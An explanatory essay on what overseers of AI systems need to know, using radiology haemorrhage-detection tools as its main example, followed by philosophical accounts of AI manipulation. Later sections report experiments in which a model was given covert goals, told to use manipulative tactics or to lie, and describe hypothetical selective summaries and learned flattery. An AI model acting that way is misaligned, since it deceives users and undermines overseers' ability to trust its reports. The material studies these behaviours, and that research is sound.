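# What People Must Know to Oversee AI Systems, and How AI Systems Shape What They Know

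## What is human oversight, and why does it depend on knowledge?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch the system and step in when it, or the way others use it, threatens to cause harm. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires such oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. The idea predates present-day AI, and engineers and psychologists have studied for decades how people supervise autopilots, nuclear plants and factory machinery. Unlike factory machines, many AI systems produce predictions, classifications and analyses that people use to form beliefs and make decisions. The philosopher Ramón Alvarado calls technologies designed for inquiry "epistemic technologies", where "epistemic" means concerning knowledge, belief, evidence or understanding.

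Such systems raise two questions: how they affect what people know, and what people must know to oversee them. These questions need to be treated together because overseers often get a good part of their knowledge from the system they oversee.

Radiology offers a small, well-documented example. Emergency doctors order a computed tomography (CT) scan of the head when they suspect an intracranial haemorrhage, a bleed inside the skull that needs prompt treatment. The scan uses X-rays to build cross-sectional images. Several companies sell software that analyses each new scan and flags those that may show a bleed so that a radiologist can read them sooner. The radiologist reads the scan, accepts or disregards the flag, and signs a report that other doctors act on.

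### Monitoring and intervention

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate effort to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job by enough. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight succeeds if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Because the effort must be deliberate, the definition excludes a colleague who happens to notice a mistake. An organisation has to assign the role and train someone for it.

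Monitoring most plainly depends on knowledge. Gaube and colleagues treat it as a problem of detecting signals. The overseer looks for cues that something is wrong, and success depends on whether the cues are available and whether she notices them and reads them correctly. Intervention needs authority, skill and time, but it also depends on monitoring, since an overseer who can stop a system but cannot tell when to do so reduces risk only by chance. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues list causal power, self-control and fitting intentions alongside knowledge as conditions for oversight.

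Writers on AI often use the phrases human "in the loop" and human "on the loop" loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose a causal test to distinguish them. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an output without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces an output by default but the person can prevent, change or override it. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. For example, a machine that acts only after someone approves its suggestion has a human in the loop. If the machine acts unless someone vetoes its suggestion within thirty seconds, the human is on the loop, though the two arrangements may feel much alike to the person at the screen.

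Baum and Laux disagree that a gate, where a person must approve every output, offers stronger protection than an overseer who watches and can step in. The person at the gate may approve every output without looking, and so oversee nothing. An overseer who watches all day and changes nothing may still be doing the job well if she would have stopped a bad output. Whether she would have stopped it depends largely on knowledge, because she would first have had to recognise it as bad.

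The radiologist holds both positions. She is on the loop for the flags, which the tool issues without anyone's approval, and in the loop for the diagnosis, because no report goes out without her signature. Gaube and colleagues allow for this by treating "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person can combine. Baum and Laux also accept the combination but consider it a hazard, because taking part in a process can make a person lose the critical distance needed to oversee it.

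Not all oversight happens case by case. Gaube and colleagues distinguish at least three layers:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when the radiologist overrides a wrong flag.
- Systemic oversight deals with performance over many cases. Senior radiologists and safety staff might review error patterns each month and restrict the tool to certain patients, or ask the vendor to retrain it.
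- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, and it is the business of regulators and compliance officers.

People at different layers of oversight need different knowledge. A radiologist reading one scan cannot tell that the tool has become less accurate since the hospital changed scanners, so she depends on reports from a safety officer who has a year of figures. The safety officer depends on the radiologist's reports, because those figures don't show whether tonight's flag is right.

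### Knowing that an output is right, and understanding why

Believing something, in the philosopher's sense, means taking it to be true, but knowing it requires more. On the traditional analysis, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, a person knows something only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. Someone who feels sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does.

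Philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief. Some say it is the person's evidence, meaning the information she has that bears on whether the belief is true. Others say it is whether the process that formed the belief tends to produce true beliefs. The difference matters for people who rely on machines, such as a radiologist who accepts the flags of a very accurate tool but has never seen any figures on its accuracy. On the second view, her beliefs can count as justified because the process is reliable, while on the first, it depends on what evidence she has.

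Most philosophers now think that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge, and the CT tool shows how. Suppose the software flags a scan because of a harmless calcified artery, but the scan also happens to contain a small bleed elsewhere that the software did not detect. A doctor who trusts the flag has a true and perhaps well-justified belief that the patient is bleeding, but she is right by luck. The case would still count as a success in a tally of right and wrong flags.

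The doctor here doesn't understand why the tool produced its output. Understanding why something happened means grasping what it depended on. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a person understands why a house burned down when she grasps that faulty wiring caused the fire, and not lightning or a stray cigarette. Many philosophers think understanding also involves an ability, so that someone who understands an engine can anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. A radiologist who understood the tool in this way could say which scans would cause it to make errors.

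A person can therefore know that an output is right without understanding why the system produced it, or understand why the system produced an output that is wrong. A radiologist who sees the bleed for herself knows that the flag is right, even if she doesn't know what prompted it. Another may understand that a calcification set off the flag, and so know that the flag is wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether one person can give another understanding simply by stating it. Some hold that each person has to grasp it first-hand, while others think that telling is enough when the listener has the right background. The dispute bears on any system that gives reasons along with its outputs.

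Opacity is an obstacle to this second achievement. A system is opaque to a person when its output depends on steps or representations that the person cannot survey or understand. The haemorrhage tools are opaque to hospitals at least partly because of how companies sell them. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes all the radiology models in clinical use under US clearance as black boxes, whose training data and internal values the user cannot inspect. Disclosure alone would not make such a tool transparent, since a person can have every number inside a model and still not understand what the numbers do.

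### What the radiologist can know, and from where

Much of what the radiologist needs to know is on the scan. She can see without software whether there is a bleed, where it is and how large it is. Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, measured how well readers detect bleeds from the scan alone. Over three months at the Geneva University Hospitals, they ran a commercial AI tool on emergency head scans and hid its results from the radiologists. Of 2,153 scans, 331 showed a bleed, according to the senior radiologist's final report. Trainee radiologists found 96.4% of these and the tool found 84%. The trainees also raised far fewer false alarms.

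Radiologists can recognise most of the tool's mistakes. It flagged 101 scans that showed no bleed, and the causes included thickened membranes (35 scans), dense masses (16), image artefacts (16), calcifications (10) and blood vessels (10). All of these look bright on a CT scan, as fresh blood does, but Pedrini and colleagues note that radiologists would not ordinarily confuse them with it. This makes head CT a favourable case for oversight, because the overseer can examine the scan herself and interpret it better than the tool does. An official who oversees a system that predicts which borrowers will default cannot check its predictions this way, because the defaults have not happened yet.

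The tool's track record provides another kind of knowledge. In Geneva, roughly one flag in four was wrong, and about 3% of the scans without a flag contained a haemorrhage. The tool found 97.7% of haemorrhages when several types occurred together, but only 58.5% of those that were purely subdural, lying between the brain and its outer covering. A radiologist who knows this can look harder where the tool is weak, but she cannot tell from the record which of tonight's four flags is wrong.

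A tool's record in one setting is also an unreliable guide to how it will perform in another. Pedrini and colleagues collected five earlier studies of the same software, in which the share of haemorrhages found ranged from 68.2% to 92.3%. The share of flags that are right also depends on how many patients have a bleed. When the US medical regulator, the FDA (2025), cleared a tool named Scaida BrainCT-ICH, the supporting test covered 294 scans, of which 63.9% showed a bleed. The tool caught 86.7% of the bleeds and correctly left 88.7% of the other scans unflagged. With that mix of patients, about 93% of its flags would be right. In a department like Geneva's, where 15.4% of scans show a bleed, the same two rates would make only about 58% of flags right, because there are many more scans without a bleed that the tool could flag by mistake.

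The radiologist can learn some things only from the tool or its maker, such as which part of the image triggered the flag and how close the decision was. The software in Geneva marked the suspect region with a heat map. Scaida BrainCT-ICH gives neither the location nor the type of the suspected bleed, and according to the FDA's summary, radiologists remain responsible for viewing the full images. The absence of a flag can also be ambiguous. Gaube and colleagues mention that some scans never reach the AI server, and the radiologist may be unable to tell these from scans that the software analysed and did not flag.

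Outside checks can fill part of this gap. Fang and colleagues trained five models of their own to detect haemorrhages and compared them with a commercial tool on 2,919 scans. The tool was right on about 80% of all the scans and on 91% of those where all five models agreed with it, so agreement was some evidence that the tool was right. But on 138 scans the tool and all five models were wrong, mostly because the bleed was extremely faint or because something else closely resembled one. Models trained for the same task can make the same mistakes, and in those cases their agreement is falsely reassuring.

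### Where the two questions meet

When a driver reads the fuel gauge, she forms a belief about the fuel, and the gauge is only what the philosopher John Greco calls the vehicle of that belief. An AI system's flag on a head scan works the same way when a radiologist uses it to learn about the patient. As an overseer, however, she must also ask whether the system is working, while its output is already shaping her view of the patient. The flag determines which scan she opens first, a heat map draws her eye to one region and away from others, and the absence of a flag may reassure her.

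The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this influence. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The setting was artificial, since the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Still, the readers could see the mammograms themselves, just as the radiologist can see the scan.

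Radiologists describe themselves quite differently. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used a haemorrhage detection tool in their daily work. Half said they trusted the tool when it agreed with them, but only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Four admitted to looking less thoroughly after a negative result. Yet 20 said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the tool having no influence on them. The survey does not refute the experiment, because the respondents knew the tool's faults well and were reporting what they believed about their own habits.

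Some of this influence is helpful. The tool had flagged six of the 12 haemorrhages that the Geneva trainees missed, and a radiologist who ignored every flag would lose that help. According to Baum and Laux, oversight needs a capacity for judgement that is at least partly independent of the system. They worry in particular about a clinician who has worked with a predictive system for so long that she has absorbed its way of assessing risk and uses it even when she overrules the system.

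A hospital could protect the radiologist's independence by having her read each scan before she sees the tool's result, much as the Geneva study did. But these tools exist to bring urgent scans forward, which requires a result before she reads the scan. Even if the software hid the flag, a scan's place at the head of the queue would reveal it.

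## In what sense does an AI system manipulate epistemic content?

Ramón Alvarado argues in *AI as an Epistemic Technology* (2023) that developers build AI to "manipulate epistemic content such as data". He uses "manipulate" roughly as one might say that a mathematician manipulates symbols. Epistemic content is what inquiry uses and produces, such as data, predictions and explanations. Alvarado uses "AI" broadly, to include older machine-learning methods, large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it) and image generators.

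### Context, content and operation

Alvarado starts from the thought that technologies differ in what people design them for, what they do and how they do it. He sets a condition under each heading:

- Context: designers intend an epistemic technology for settings such as inquiry.
- Content: it works on epistemic content such as data.
- Operation: it does so through epistemic operations such as prediction and analysis.

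He then argues that AI meets all three conditions, and that this sets it apart even from other epistemic technologies.

Defining epistemic technologies by their design rather than their use excludes things that merely happen to help someone find something out. *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments* (Alvarado, 2020) gives the example of an ordinary light switch in a laboratory, which helps researchers see what they are doing, although its maker had no scientific function in mind. Alvarado later adds the coffee maker, which keeps researchers awake. Defining a thing by its design also explains how it can fail and keep its identity, as a broken corkscrew is still a corkscrew.

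Meeting the context condition is not enough. A mechanical shaker built for chemistry laboratories meets it, but Alvarado's *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?* (2022) groups the shaker with the bulldozer, among machines that enhance physical abilities. The shaker works on liquids, so it fails the content condition. A hard drive built to hold an observatory's measurements meets the content condition but only stores the measurements, so it fails the operation condition. Alvarado draws a similar line within computing. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, performs low-level operations, while machine-learning algorithms perform higher-level ones that he is willing to call epistemic. He grants that some readers will find this a stretch.

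Alvarado prefers "epistemic" to "cognitive" because, in his view, epistemic tasks need cognitive processes, but many cognitive processes serve no epistemic task. On some philosophers' broad usage, for example, a plant's processing of light in photosynthesis may count as cognitive, but it would be quite a leap to infer that the plant gains knowledge. *AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019), by contrast, examines which human cognitive capacities AI might extend. Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, prefers "cognition technology" because she is interested in how AI enters one person's decisions, and she takes Alvarado's term to concern science. His phrase "epistemic contexts such as inquiry", however, seems wide enough to include a radiologist's diagnosis as well.

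### What AI adds to a telescope or a calculator

Alvarado builds on the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who compared computational methods with scientific instruments in *Extending Ourselves* (2004). Humphreys argued that instruments had widened people's access to the physical world and that computation had widened their ability to model it mathematically. Both are "epistemic enhancers", which extend what a person can know. Alvarado treats epistemic technologies as only one kind of epistemic enhancer, since a method such as the blind experiment can also enhance knowers.

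Humphreys distinguishes three forms of enhancement. Extrapolation extends an ability people already have, as a telescope extends sight. Conversion turns what one sense could register into a form suited to another. Augmentation gives people access to features of the world that they cannot detect in their original form. A CT scanner augments by converting, since it displays measurements of X-rays, which people cannot sense, as shades of grey.

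Software that detects haemorrhages takes the image that the scanner has already produced and carries out part of the reading. A calculator also takes over a mental task, but its user chooses the sum and engineers wrote the rule. In machine learning, developers supply examples and a training procedure finds the rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), researchers often use machine learning where they do not know the causal relationships, or where there are none to find, while simulations mostly rest on established theory. AI therefore adds an estimate about the case at hand, using a rule that nobody wrote. The estimate need not be better than a person's. The Geneva trainees outperformed the software, so any enhancement there lay in speed and in catching a few bleeds that the trainees missed.

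Humphreys doubted in 2004 that computers augment at all. He thought they solved mathematical problems faster than people could but did not reveal mathematical features that people were unequipped to detect. Alvarado finds this "somewhat misguided". The notation of calculus and the concept of an average once opened up new areas of knowledge, and he suggests that the representations inside neural networks might do the same. The dispute matters for oversight because an expert can in principle repeat, more slowly, the work of a system that only extrapolates. A system that augments may respond to a pattern in a scan that no radiologist could see, so radiologists could not check its output by looking at the scan.

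Some philosophers reject the idea that instruments enlarge what people observe. *Empiricism for cyborgs* (Toon, 2014) describes Bas van Fraassen's view that observation is limited to the unaided senses and that instruments such as microscopes and CT scanners create new things to look at. Van Fraassen compares what a microscope shows to a rainbow, which everyone can see and photograph although there is no such object in the sky. The disagreement is sharpest over things like microbes, which nobody can see without an instrument, and less sharp over a bleed inside the skull, which a surgeon can see by opening it. Alvarado's definition could hold whichever side is right, because he classifies technologies by their design.

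### One CT image, from pixel values to a sentence

A CT scanner computes how strongly each small block of tissue weakens the X-rays and records the results on a scale where water is 0 and air is −1,000. Normal brain tissue lies roughly between 20 and 45, and freshly clotted blood between about 50 and 80, which is why a bleed looks bright. One slice commonly has 512 rows and 512 columns, which makes 262,144 values, and these values are data. Someone who knew the scale could turn any one of them into a statement about how strongly a block of tissue weakens X-rays, but nobody reads a scan one value at a time.

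The detection software multiplies and adds a scan's pixel values through many layers, using weights fixed in training, to produce a score, such as 0.83. Alvarado notes that, strictly speaking, such software deals with statistical patterns in pixel values and not with images. The score of 0.83 is a probability only if about 83 of every 100 scans with that score contain a bleed.

Suppose the manufacturer has set a threshold of 0.5. The score exceeds it, and the words "suspected haemorrhage" appear beside the patient's name. The data has now become a claim about the patient that a radiologist can believe or reject. Whether that claim appears depends heavily on the manufacturer's choices. With a threshold of 0.9, the same score would have produced no words.

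The radiologist then opens the scan and writes "acute subdural haematoma over the left hemisphere". This is the first assertion about the patient by someone who can be held accountable for it. It is also more specific than the flag, and the emergency doctor who reads it believes it because the radiologist wrote it.

These steps produce beliefs that fall between two kinds philosophers usually treat separately, those acquired from instruments and those acquired from testimony. In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, Freiman (2023) observes that theories of instruments concern whether the device and the user's eyes are reliable. Applied to the green light on a phone charger, they would cover what causes it to shine but neglect the proposition that the battery is full. Theories of testimony do cover propositions, but they presuppose a human speaker. Freiman therefore proposes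 a separate category, "technology-based beliefs", for what people learn from machines that produce natural language. The haemorrhage flag is close to the green light. If a language model drafts the radiology report, however, the radiologist receives a complete sentence that no person has yet asserted, and her job changes from writing a claim to deciding whether to adopt one.

### Must the system handle propositions, or know anything?

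Alvarado's definition can accommodate the objection that software only computes numbers and so cannot process anything true or false, because the content condition mentions data and does not require propositions inside the machine. But nearly every computer handles data, so the operation condition has to distinguish AI from a spreadsheet, and the border between arithmetic and analysis is not sharp. In the encyclopedia's account of simulations, the philosopher Eric Winsberg remarks that successful studies involve drawing inferences from numbers as well as computing them. He is describing whole studies, in which people choose the techniques and justify the conclusions. A critic could similarly argue that people make the predictions, using numbers that the AI system calculates.

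A case from Babushkina gives the critic some support. A person must decide whether to adopt an animal she cannot see, and her only information is a percentage from an image classifier that rates how far the animal is a dog rather than a wolf. She does not know that the classifier identifies wolves by the snow in the background. The percentage does not settle what she should believe, so she must decide that herself. Still, the percentage is more than arithmetic. Developers fitted the classifier to photographs labelled "dog" and "wolf", which is why its output can be wrong about the animal.

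Whether the system's own states mean anything is a further question. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a philosophical work that argues partly through dialogue, has a sceptical character, Alfred, who does not care whether a self-driving car knows about a pedestrian, so long as it changes course when the detector beeps. His opponent replies that one could drop talk of content for people too, and that something is surely gained by keeping it. This reply does not prove that AI systems have contentful states, but it does mean that a sceptic needs a reason for denying them that would not apply equally to human beings. Alvarado's definition does not depend on the answer, since the meaning that people give the outputs through labels and training data would be enough to satisfy it.

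The system also does not have to know anything. Alvarado uses "epistemic" for the practices of creating and acquiring knowledge more than for mental states such as belief, and he says explicitly that it does not imply success. A false model can still be an epistemic enhancer in principle. He mentions a difficulty for this position from Luciano Floridi and colleagues, who hold that software cannot malfunction in the way a hammer can. They say a word processor that fails to process words is not a word processor. By the same reasoning, a haemorrhage detector that did no better than chance would not be a detector. Alvarado leaves the matter open. The objection does not apply to a tool that only misses some bleeds. But because "epistemic" does not imply success, an overseer who learns that a system is an epistemic technology has learned what it is for and does not yet have a reason to believe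 its outputs.

### AI that controls machines or entertains

In an earlier draft, Alvarado (2022) described AI as "exclusively and intrinsically" designed to enhance people as knowers. A single counterexample, such as a warehouse robot, would refute that claim. The published version uses "first and foremost" and "primarily" instead. This wording allows for exceptions, but it turns the thesis into a claim about what AI is mainly for, which could change as companies find new uses for it.

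Emergency braking software in a car estimates from camera data whether a pedestrian is ahead. If it sounds a warning, the driver forms a belief, and the system resembles the haemorrhage tool. If the estimate goes straight to the brakes, the system still works on data by prediction, but nobody learns anything from it in time to matter, and driving is not inquiry. A defender of the definition could borrow Alvarado's distinction between a carburettor's purpose (mixing fuel and oxygen), its means (valves) and its wider role (letting an engine run). The pedestrian detector likewise has an epistemic purpose within a machine that has no such purpose. That seems a reasonable way to save the definition, but the definition then applies to a component of the car and no longer to the car's AI as a whole.

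Entertainment systems are harder to fit under the definition. An image generator that draws a dragon for a film relies on patterns in data, but its makers do not offer the dragon as evidence of anything. Someone could use the same generator to fake a photograph of a riot, and viewers might believe it. This use would not make the generator an epistemic technology, because the definition depends on what a system is designed to do. The definition can therefore exclude systems that have a large effect on what people believe. It fits diagnostic, forecasting and research systems well, but the thesis that AI in general is an epistemic technology is less secure.

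### Instrument or epistemic agent?

A more recent proposal starts from a system's effects. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, defines an epistemic AI agent as an entity that can pursue epistemic goals without sustained human input and that actively shapes the epistemic environment outside itself. Epistemic goals include gaining information and avoiding error. A system that designed and ran its own experiments would qualify, as would one that reorganised an archive and so changed which records people could easily find. The haemorrhage tool would not, because it analyses whichever scans the hospital sends it.

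Marchal and colleagues separate this from a narrower kind of epistemic agency, reflecting on and revising one's own beliefs. They acknowledge that scholars dispute whether AI systems have justified beliefs, but set the question aside because ethics and safety depend on the systems' impact. They may not be able to set it aside completely, because they also describe an agent in general as something that acts to realise goals in light of its beliefs about its environment, which still relies on some thin notion of belief.

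*The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* uses a less demanding standard. It applies the term to software that drafts medical notes from conversations, because the software selects and formulates clinical information and so shapes the record used in later decisions. The software does not have to pursue goals autonomously. By that standard, even the haemorrhage tool might qualify, since it helps determine what a radiologist believes.

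Other writers reject the label. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that generative systems lack internal mechanisms for checking claims and maintaining beliefs, so plausible wording replaces evaluation. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that scientists ordinarily trust colleagues who can be held accountable for what they do, but now depend on AI applications that are not agents and so are not proper objects of such trust.

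Much of this disagreement comes from different uses of the word "agent". A system could run a literature search for a week, publish the results and change what a research field believes, and still be unable to answer for any of it. It would be an agent by Marchal and colleagues' definition, but Koskinen's worry would still apply. The remaining dispute is a factual one about how far a given system checks its claims against evidence and corrects them, and the answer may differ between a bare language model and one that can run experiments. Alvarado calls AI a technology, but adds in a note that such artifacts may also be epistemic agents in their own right because they carry out epistemic tasks for people.

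### Two meanings of "manipulate"

Alvarado defines manipulating epistemic content as transforming it, as when software turns pixel values into a score. "Processing" is a less ambiguous word for this, because manipulation in the everyday sense acts on a person rather than on content. It influences what the person believes or does by getting around their reasoning.

An AI system can manipulate epistemic content, in the sense of processing it, without manipulating people. The Geneva software turned scans into predictions that the radiologists never saw, so it could not have influenced their readings, let alone manipulated them. Even when people do see an output, it may influence them through their own reasoning. A radiologist who sees a flag, looks again and finds a bleed has changed her mind because of what is on the scan. A wrong flag may mislead her, as a broken thermometer may mislead a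 nurse, but an error alone is not manipulation.

Influence does not require the processing either. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the experimenters chose which suggestions would be wrong, but the suggestions were presented as an AI product's and still swayed the people reading the mammograms.

An AI system can process content and manipulate a person at the same time. A chatbot that identifies a user's fears from earlier messages and words its advice to exploit them is processing content, and it may also be manipulating the user. To tell whether it is, one would have to examine how the message affects the user, not just how the system computed it.

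## Can an AI system manipulate what people believe?

AI systems can change what people believe, and several experiments have measured by how much. Whether they manipulate people is harder to say, because philosophers disagree about what separates manipulation from persuasion. According to some, a system with no intentions could manipulate its overseer, while others think only the people who build or deploy it could.

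### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An app that detected when a user was tired and chose that moment to offer an expensive subscription would fit the definition. They think such practices can cost people money, but that the deeper harm is to people's autonomy, their capacity to govern themselves. Klenk and Hancock, in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue in reply that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that anyone who claims manipulative technology reduces autonomy has to show it empirically.

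The philosopher Michael Klenk also denies that manipulation must be secret. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he points out that it is sometimes overt, as when a friend openly sulks until she gets her way. He distinguishes manipulators from persuaders by whether they care about showing the other person good reasons. A manipulator chooses whatever works, whether or not it reveals any. Klenk first called this attitude "carelessness", but he drops the word in *Rethinking Manipulation* because it suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care. His example of a manipulator is someone who shares fake news to show which group they belong to. Unlike a deceiver, this person need not want anyone to believe a falsehood, but the wish to reveal reasons plays no part in what they share.

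A third account concerns how the influence affects a person's reasoning. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning and other trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. Google DeepMind has adopted this distinction for its safety tests. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) adds that the process of manipulation is always harmful, because it subverts a person's reasoning, and that the outcome may cause further harm. The company's announcement of that work, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), describes harmful manipulation more narrowly, as tricking people into harmful choices. A chatbot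 that frightened someone into a healthier diet would be manipulating them under the paper's definition, but perhaps not under the announcement's.

### A selective summary, a flattering answer and a false claim

Suppose a hospital committee is deciding whether to keep its haemorrhage software and asks an AI assistant to summarise the tool's record. Everything in the assistant's summary is true, but it includes the tool's high success rate on haemorrhages of several types at once and leaves out its much lower rate on purely subdural ones.

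Susser and colleagues would call this manipulation if the assistant hid the omission and exploited a weakness, such as readers' tendency to treat a fluent summary as complete. A summary headed "Strengths of the tool" would hide much less. Klenk would still ask why the assistant chose that figure. If it chose the figure because good news wins contract renewals, the summary is manipulative even if it hides nothing. If it had room for only one number and misjudged which was more important, it made a mistake.

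The answer is less definite under the third account, because the summary consists of relevant facts but misrepresents the record as a whole. Akbulut and colleagues do not seem to treat one-sidedness as enough to make material manipulative, since even their comparison group, who read cards instead of talking to an AI system, saw material that favoured one side.

Suppose a radiologist tells a chatbot that she overruled a flag and asks whether she was right. The chatbot praises her experience and agrees. She can see the praise, but if she doesn't see that its purpose is to please her, it could be covert influence that exploits vanity. On Klenk's account, it is manipulation if the chatbot would have praised anyone who asked, because her reading of the scan then made no difference to the answer. It also fits the third account, since people tend to be less critical of someone who compliments them.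 But researchers who list manipulative tactics differ on whether to include flattery. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) lists it among 17 tactics, while Akbulut and colleagues leave it out of their eight.

The last case comes from a real experiment, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Researchers instructed a model to persuade people to choose a particular answer to a question, authorised it to lie, and told it that whether the answer was correct was not important. This is close to what Klenk means by indifference. Akbulut and colleagues would also count any resulting lie as manipulation, because they treat deception as a form of manipulation.

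The case is harder to judge under the account based on secrecy. According to the instructions, participants had signed a waiver acknowledging that they might be deceived. A general warning does not reveal which claims are false, so much of the influence stays hidden. But believing a friendly adviser may not be a weakness, and if it is not, a plain lie might be wrong without being manipulative.

### Does manipulation require an intention?

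Susser and colleagues define manipulation as a use of technology, which suggests that somebody is using it. On that reading, if a vendor set up the assistant to make its product look good, the vendor manipulates the committee through the software. Akbulut and colleagues also appear to require an intention, because they define a manipulator as "deliberately" circumventing a person's capacity to reason. In their tests, however, they count tactics in the text and measure what people believe afterwards, without testing for an intention, and they supplied the hidden goal themselves.

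Klenk's account more readily allows for manipulation by a system that intends nothing. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* is about non-accidental influence, which can include influence by generative AI. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on users' ratings, and users rate flattering answers highly. The chatbot will then flatter people because flattery raised its ratings, so the flattery is not accidental, even if neither the chatbot nor the developer intended it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) similarly holds that AI manipulation can emerge from training without any malicious instruction.

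A critic could object that this makes too much count as manipulation, because ratings also shape the chatbot's accurate answers, and it would be odd to call those manipulative. A defender of Klenk could reply that whether the answers are manipulative depends on why they earned their ratings. If the raters checked the claims and rewarded the correct ones, then training made the answers depend on good reasons. This reply seems right, but it means that nobody can tell from an answer's text alone whether it was manipulative.

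### What Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, which work beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it also requires significant harm.

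The wording combines several of the philosophers' ideas. Subliminal techniques are hidden, and the clause on vulnerabilities resembles the account by Susser and colleagues. The word "purposefully" suggests an intention, but the phrase "or the effect" means that nobody has to intend the distortion. The wording leaves unclear whether flattery a chatbot learned in training could count as purposeful.

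The ban in Article 5 requires more than a changed belief. It would not apply if the selective summary only gave the committee too high an opinion of the software, but it might apply if the committee kept the software as a result and the software then missed a patient's bleed.

Akbulut and colleagues chose to measure more than the law forbids because they could not ethically cause significant harm to participants, and because they argue that small harms to individuals may add up across a society. Developers testing a model before release can also observe its behaviour much more reliably than its eventual consequences.

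### An experiment with 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, on people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Each participant considered a question about public policy, finance or health, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition, how to divide a hypothetical $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two invented food supplements to choose.

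The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups of roughly equal size. For two of the groups, they gave the model a covert goal. They told it to use particular manipulative tactics with the "explicit" group, and not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone in the "non-explicit" group. People in both groups exchanged at least five messages with the model. The third group read the one-sided cards.

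Participants stated their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers counted a view as flipped if it crossed the midpoint towards the goal. They counted it as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned that way moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. Participants could then act on their view, for example by signing a petition, asking to speak to an adviser, or giving up or staking part of their bonus.

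The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of each outcome after talking to the model with the odds after reading the cards. A value of 1 means no difference. The first number in each cell is for the explicit group and the second for the non-explicit group.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| View strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| View flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
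| Petition signed or advice requested | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Money committed | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The effects were largest in finance. Among people who initially preferred the other fund, 65% of the explicit group and 62% of the non-explicit group switched, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. Actions changed less than beliefs. The model made people more likely to sign a petition and to stake their bonus on their investment, but the researchers found no reliable effect on donations, requests for advice or spending on supplements.

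In health, the non-explicit model was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. The health cards, which took the form of reviews from a focus group, were unusually effective, and participants found the model repetitive and less helpful on this subject. Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

The comparison with the cards cannot separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of talking to a chatbot, which can answer questions and respond to doubts. An honest chatbot that argued openly for the same fund might have influenced people just as much, but the experiments did not include one. The difference between the two AI groups is more informative because it shows the effect of telling the model to use manipulative tactics.

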